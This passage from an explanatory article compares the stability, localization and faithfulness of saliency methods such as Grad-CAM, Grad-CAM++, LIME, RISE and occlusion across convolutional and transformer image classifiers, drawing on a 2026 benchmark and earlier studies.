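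Plain Grad-CAM uses no random numbers, so the model, picture, class and target layer determine the activations and gradients, and therefore the map. The explainer's part of the variation is zero apart from rounding. This is also true of plain gradients, Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, and occlusion, so the property is shared by both gradient and perturbation methods. Not all gradient methods have it, because SmoothGrad uses random noise, which adds variation from the explainer.

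Fixing LIME's random seed makes the program produce the same map each time, but the map still depends on an arbitrary number. Settings also cause variation, which the formula covers only if we treat the setting as random too. For example, two Grad-CAM users who choose different layers will get different maps, even though Grad-CAM does no random sampling.

An explanation method that adds no variation of its own can still be wrong in the same way every time. Averaging over models doesn't reliably make a map more accurate either. Chen and colleagues tested their approach on voltage signals where they knew the location of each disturbance. For the seven types of disturbance that were hard enough to show differences between methods, averaging occlusion maps over five networks raised the overlap with the true location from 0.26 to 0.30, but the share of the heat that fell on the disturbance dropped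 from 0.17 to 0.15.

### Thirteen methods compared

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct comparison of the two families. The benchmark applied 13 methods to eight architectures, ResNet-50 and seven transformers or hybrids, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and always explaining the class the network predicted. Two of the methods need attention weights and ran on only one transformer.

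The table gives the Max-Sensitivity of the other 11 methods, where lower is steadier. The times are averages over all the architectures:

| Method | Max-Sensitivity on ResNet-50 | Range over eight architectures | Milliseconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 0.17 to 17.18 | 24 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.24 to 0.70 | 21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.18 to 1.94 | 27 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 to 0.44 | 670 |
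| VarGrad | 0.61 | 0.61 to 73.49 | 40 |
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 0.77 to 2.69 | 32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.86 to 1.75 | 480 |
| Gradient times input | 0.91 | 0.91 to 3.29 | 22 |
| Occlusion | 0.94 | 0.71 to 1.45 | 11,011 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.96 | 0.95 to 1.61 | 33 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.27 to 3.18 | 1,488 |

VarGrad plots the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, whereas SmoothGrad plots their average. GradientSHAP resembles Integrated Gradients but chooses its baselines at random and adds noise.

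On ResNet-50, the steadiness of a method has little to do with how much of the method a user can edit. LIME, whose regions a user can redraw, is the least steady of the methods compared, while RISE, which has no regions to redraw, is nearly as steady as Grad-CAM. Occlusion is less steady than the plain gradient, even though it draws no random samples.

LIME's score may combine several kinds of variation. The model responds a little differently to the altered image, LIME may draw new samples, and the superpixel program may put the borders elsewhere. Fixing the regions by hand would remove the variation in borders. Nishankar and colleagues compared the methods only at their standard settings, so they didn't test whether adjusting the regions or the fill makes the map steadier or more accurate.

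RISE scored well even though Brunke and colleagues found that repeated runs often disagreed. Part of the reason may be that Nishankar and colleagues fixed the seed. If RISE uses the same masks for the original picture and the altered one, its sampling error largely cancels. RISE maps are also very even. On a concentration scale where 0 means the same value everywhere, RISE scored 0.03 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.76 for LIME. Every value in a RISE map includes the general level of the model's output, and this shared part changes little when the picture changes.

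*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) gives some support to the order at the top. It found an average Max-Sensitivity of 0.002 for RISE, 0.013 for Grad-CAM, 0.014 for occlusion and 0.168 for plain gradients. These figures are on a different scale from the 2026 ones. RISE and Grad-CAM did well in both studies, but occlusion was about level with Grad-CAM in 2020 and worse than the plain gradient in 2026. Li and colleagues also found that the order changed when they altered the images more strongly.

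The differences in running time matter in practice. Occlusion took about 415 times as long as Grad-CAM, LIME 56 times and RISE 25 times. A radiologist could wait eleven seconds for one occlusion map, but trying ten combinations of fill-in value and square size would take almost two minutes, and explaining 1,000 scans once would take three hours. The times depend on the number of samples and the hardware, and RISE took far longer in Hartley and colleagues' tests. The small differences among the fast methods mean little, since SmoothGrad appears faster than a plain gradient here even though it has to compute several gradients.

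Some of the differences in steadiness are also too small to rely on. The results come from a single run with one seed, and each Max-Sensitivity score uses only three altered copies of the image. A test across the eight architectures distinguished RISE from GradientSHAP and LIME but not from Grad-CAM. The networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so architecture alone may not explain differences in their results.

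It is also unclear how many images were used to compute the pointing-game scores for the last three architectures. All but one of the 33 scores are multiples of 0.02, which would be expected with 50 images but would be an odd coincidence with 1,000, so the scores may be less precise than they appear.

### Grad-CAM on transformers

To apply Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, software arranges the patch tokens in a grid and treats each embedding dimension as a feature map. ViT-B/16, the standard design, has 196 patch tokens, which form a 14-by-14 grid. The final patch tokens cannot serve as the target layer because the network computes its class scores from the class token alone, so the gradients at the patch tokens are zero. Nishankar and colleagues instead used the start of the last block.

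Grad-CAM located objects well on this network, with its brightest point inside the object's box for 93 percent of images. Although it has no sampling noise, its steadiness score differed sevenfold between two tests. Its Max-Sensitivity was 1.94 in the main benchmark, which used a popular software package, and 0.27 when the researchers reran the test on 100 images with their own code. They attribute the difference to the software and the choice of target layer, which most users never see.

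Grad-CAM failed most clearly on two sizes of EfficientViT, a network that uses linear attention, which replaces the softmax in ordinary attention layers with a calculation that needs less computation. Its brightest point fell inside the box for 70 percent of images on the smaller network and 55 percent on the larger one, while a random point would land there about 60 percent of the time. The maps were also unsteady, with Max-Sensitivity of 1.19 and 1.70.

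EfficientViT still ends in a 7-by-7 grid of features that Grad-CAM can use. Nishankar and colleagues think Grad-CAM has trouble with it because linear attention lets every position gather information from the whole image, which makes the positions more alike. In 20 images, the relative variation across the grid was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin-B, a transformer whose attention layers connect only patches in the same window. If the positions are nearly alike, small differences decide where the heatmap peaks. This can't be the whole explanation, because ViT-B/16 also gathers information from the whole image, and Grad-CAM found the objects when applied to that model.

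Grad-CAM++ failed on a different set of networks. Its Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 averaged 17.18. When the researchers repeated the test on 100 images, the median was 2.0, the mean 18.1 and the highest value 523, so a few images accounted for most of the average. On MaxViT-S, whose attention also reaches across the whole image, Grad-CAM++ returned a blank or constant map for 78 of the 100 images. On Swin-B it was as steady as Grad-CAM, with a median of 0.18 for both.

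Nishankar and colleagues attribute these failures to the denominator in the Grad-CAM++ formula, which can come close to zero. They argue that global attention makes this more likely because every token contributes a term and the terms can cancel. Attention within small windows leaves fewer terms. The pattern of failures fits this explanation, but they report no measurements of the denominator.

The type of activation may also matter. Activations in a ReLU network are never negative, which keeps the simplified formula's denominator away from zero wherever the gradient is positive. Transformer features can be negative, so the denominator could approach zero even where the gradient is positive.

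RISE's steadiness varied least across the architectures. It was steadier than Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 and on both sizes of EfficientViT. Only attention rollout was steadier on ViT-B/16, at 0.09. Rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace which patches reach the class token. Its maps were so diffuse that their brightest point fell inside the box only slightly more often than a random point did.

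The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the network. Rankings by the pointing game had an average rank correlation of only 0.35 between pairs of architectures, and 0.17 between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT. How Grad-CAM performs on a convolutional network is a poor predictor of how it behaves on a transformer with linear attention.

### Why accuracy is harder to rank

The boxes in the benchmark's pointing game cover 59 percent of the image on average and usually sit near the middle, so any compact, central blob scores well. Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2, a hybrid of convolutions and attention. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored at least 0.92.

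Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of the heat that fell within the object's exact outline. Objects fill 18 percent of the image on average, so a uniform map would score 0.18. Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fell to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55 on this measure, so 40 to 49 percent of its heat lay outside the object. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight architectures. The researchers didn't compute this measure for RISE, occlusion or LIME.

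Li and colleagues found a similar contrast for RISE in 2020. Grad-CAM and RISE both scored 0.75 in their pointing game. But when they measured what share of the pixels with at least half the maximum heat lay on the object, Grad-CAM scored 0.58 and RISE 0.22. They suspect that RISE's masked pictures are too unlike the training images. The general background level of heat in RISE's maps probably contributes too, because it can lift much of the picture above half the maximum.

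Stricter outlines still test localization. They also penalize Grad-CAM's coarse grid, since a cell 32 pixels wide spills over the edge of an object even when the network used only what is inside. To measure faithfulness, the benchmark relied mainly on faithfulness correlation, which hides 224 pixels, records how much the output changes, and repeats this 20 times. It then correlates these changes with the total heat on the hidden pixels.

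This measure could not rank the methods. Their average scores ran from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test found no consistent order (p = 0.57). This is unsurprising if the 224 pixels are scattered at random. Hiding less than half a percent of the image barely affects the output, and one random set of pixels holds about as much heat as another. The scores for individual images had standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25, close to the value of about 0.23 expected by chance when correlating 20 pairs of unrelated numbers. Larger patches or more repetitions might separate the methods, but Nishankar and colleagues tested only this configuration.

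A second measure hides 448 pixels at a time, and higher scores are better. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM scored 0.23, RISE 0.17, occlusion 0.16 and LIME 0.02. On ViT-B/16 the order changed, with RISE at 0.09, occlusion at 0.08 and Grad-CAM at 0.01. After correction for the number of measures tested, the differences between methods were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Neither the methods with more adjustable steps nor those with fewer did consistently better.

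Other measures of faithfulness don't answer the question, because they give conflicting results. Klein and colleagues tested whether different measures of the same quality ranked a method more consistently than chance. For occlusion and three other methods, the measures did so in only about 27 percent of cases. Earlier studies had reached contradictory conclusions about Grad-CAM.

The tests also have settings, and these can determine which method scores better. Brunke and colleagues compared a RISE map with a Grad-CAM map for a photograph of a flamingo by deleting the most important pixels first. RISE scored better when they replaced the deleted pixels with a blurred copy of the picture, and Grad-CAM scored better when they used a constant color.
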